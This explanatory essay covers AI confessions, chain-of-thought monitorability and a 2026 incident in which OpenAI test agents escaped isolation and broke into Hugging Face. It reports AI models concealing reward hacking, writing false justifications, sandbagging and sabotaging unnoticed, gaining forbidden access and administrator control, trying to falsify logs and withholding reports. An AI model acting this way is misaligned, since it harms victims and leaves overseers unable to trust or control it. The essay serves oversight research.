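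One commenter answers that a model may already have learned from human writing to report honestly, so training would only have to strengthen this tendency, and a few mistaken rewards wouldn't undo it. Another replies that the mistakes are systematic, because a convincing imitation of what a person would say earns the reward in every case where the truth would, and in some others.

Whether a model admits misconduct depends largely on how well it can predict what its judge will miss. If it often guesses wrong, false denials are risky and honesty is safer. OpenAI's test with a weak judge doesn't settle the question, because even that judge could easily confirm a wrong word count once the model had admitted it. A stricter test would use faults that the experimenters know about but the judge would struggle to verify even after a full explanation.

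### Confessions and planted backdoors

No one seems to have published a test of confessions on a model with a planted backdoor. The nearest result comes from a different method, which Li and colleagues published in 2025. According to Dietz and colleagues, training models to admit factual mistakes on simple questions also made them admit to hidden harmful objectives in adversarial tests. It might be harder to get a model to admit to a backdoor, because a backdoor depends on a trigger and a hidden objective doesn't necessarily.

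Confessions have one advantage over asking a model in general terms whether someone has tampered with it, because the request comes straight after the answer, when any trigger is still in the context and the planted behaviour may still be active. But an attacker could also train the model to give a false report in that situation.

Even without such training, a poisoned model might not treat the planted behaviour as a violation. Hu and colleagues built an agent that, when it meets a certain file path, runs a command to download and start an attacker's program. To confess, the agent would have to list "don't run programs that the user didn't ask for" among its instructions and recognise that the command broke it. The poisoned text presented the command as the normal way to handle such paths, so the agent might report it as a correct step.

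An experimenter could test this by planting a backdoor in a model, giving it confession training that never includes the trigger, and then asking it to report on both triggered and ordinary answers. The experiment would need the reports on ordinary answers because GPT-5 Thinking has made false confessions, so an admission alone proves little.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

A model writes its chain of thought while working, so reading it may be a way to check the model without asking for a report. In the letter example, the chain of thought revealed the problem before the confession did. But many of a network's calculations happen in its activations and never appear as text, and ordinary training doesn't require the text to mention everything that affected the answer.

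Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) measured how often a model's chain of thought mentions something that influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

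Some hints included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude mentioned these hints in 41 per cent of cases and R1 in 19 per cent, so both models often left out information that a safety monitor would need.

Another Anthropic experiment rewarded models during training for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models learned to exploit the hints in more than 99 per cent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time. Some wrote false justifications for the wrong answer instead. So although a chain of thought that describes cheating is useful evidence, the lack of such a description is only weak evidence that the model behaved properly.

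These tests may understate how useful the chain of thought is for harder tasks. A model can copy a hinted answer without writing out any reasoning, but a long plan may require it to write down intermediate steps and read them back. A backdoor could be more like the hint, since its trigger can lead straight to the planted behaviour.

### Less readable reasoning in 2026

By September 2026, developers had more reason to worry about relying on this record. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's fuller safety document, which calls the change a "substantial decrease".

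When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid its reasoning in innocent-looking text, which suggests that the risk is mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. But OpenAI's internal monitoring reads chains of thought as well as actions. If the system that raised these flags also read them, some of the drop could be because Astra's chains of thought revealed less of its misbehaviour,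 rather than because it behaved better.

The design of future models could widen the gap between what a network computes and what it writes. Fortune (2026) reports that experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped transformers in Astra. A looped transformer passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before writing each word. The experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies could extend the technique until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

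Confessions may hold up better under such changes, because OpenAI found that they still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. However, Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer honestly about the instructions on its list and never raise a problem that nobody thought to ask about. A chain of thought has no fixed format, so an unexpected problem is more likely to appear there.

The team also gave an automated monitor the confession, either instead of the chain of thought or alongside it. The monitor did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought in many cases, though confessions helped in some. Many of these tests measured whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, while confession training focuses on broken instructions. Barak and colleagues suggest a comparison based on cheating, which would be fairer.

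### What a deployed model can report

In all these experiments, someone requests a report and reads it. In ordinary use, a model's text goes to the user or to the application that called it, and the developer receives a report only if someone has built a way to send one. OpenAI's method, for example, uses a system message to request the confession, so an application that never sends this message won't get a confession.

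A chatbot may tell a dissatisfied user that it has passed the complaint on to its developer. That statement is false unless the application includes a tool that sends such messages.

A model also has no record of its other conversations unless the application supplies one. If a planted fault appears in one session in 10,000 and a service handles a million sessions a day, the fault would appear about 100 times a day, but the context of each affected session would contain only one case. The model couldn't tell a user whether the fault had affected others, while a developer with good logs could count the cases in minutes.

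Developers could give agents a tool for reporting problems to a person. The tool would need protection from prompt injections, which could make an agent send false reports or withhold real ones. Someone would also have to read the reports, and if an agent confessed falsely after a fifth of its sound answers, as GPT-5 Thinking did in the hallucination tests, that person would soon struggle to find the real reports among the false ones.

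Automatic monitoring doesn't rely on the model to report its own misconduct. OpenAI says it now monitors for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, and that this uses significant computing power. Such a system can compare many sessions and alert staff, but it can miss what the model neither does openly nor writes down.

### How the Hugging Face attack came to light

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay inside an isolated environment. Instead, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how the company found out:

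- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.
- On 19 July, a security monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity connected with the test. Nobody had yet linked this activity to Hugging Face.
- On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation.

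The discovery therefore came from the victim, a monitoring tool and human investigators. OpenAI's account doesn't mention any report from the agents.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour with the safety group Redwood Research. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* reports that their automated search of the transcripts found three to six agents that had briefly considered alerting people to hacking, cheating or other unwanted behaviour. None did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) puts the number of agents involved at about 1,200. At least a few of these had relevant information in their reasoning and still reported nothing, so a failure to notice doesn't explain why they didn't report it.

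Some agents also tried to falsify the record. They had found a way to work out the answers within hours, but acted as though an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. They repeatedly tried to replace the logs of their actions with evidence of honest work, and mostly failed. Platformer notes that the scorer did not check the transcripts. Confessions are meant to remove the conflict these agents faced, in which an honest record seemed likely to lose them their score.

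A reporting channel might not have stopped the attack, since OpenAI's staff had already received several warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents overloaded an internal software service, and investigators found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet by a new route.

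OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signs could have led to an earlier response. It also says the leaders responsible for handling incidents hadn't understood the importance of the agents' messages to one another. An agent's report might have had no more effect than the alerts, unless it explained what the agents were doing clearly enough for someone to stop the test.

The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to help analyse thousands of pages of transcripts. They found no specific case in which it had lied, but they could not rule out that its analysis was misleading, and they were not confident that they would have noticed.

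The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also asks that outside experts be able to run the models involved and study their training data. With that access, they could ask a model to confess after a known incident and compare its answer with the logs.
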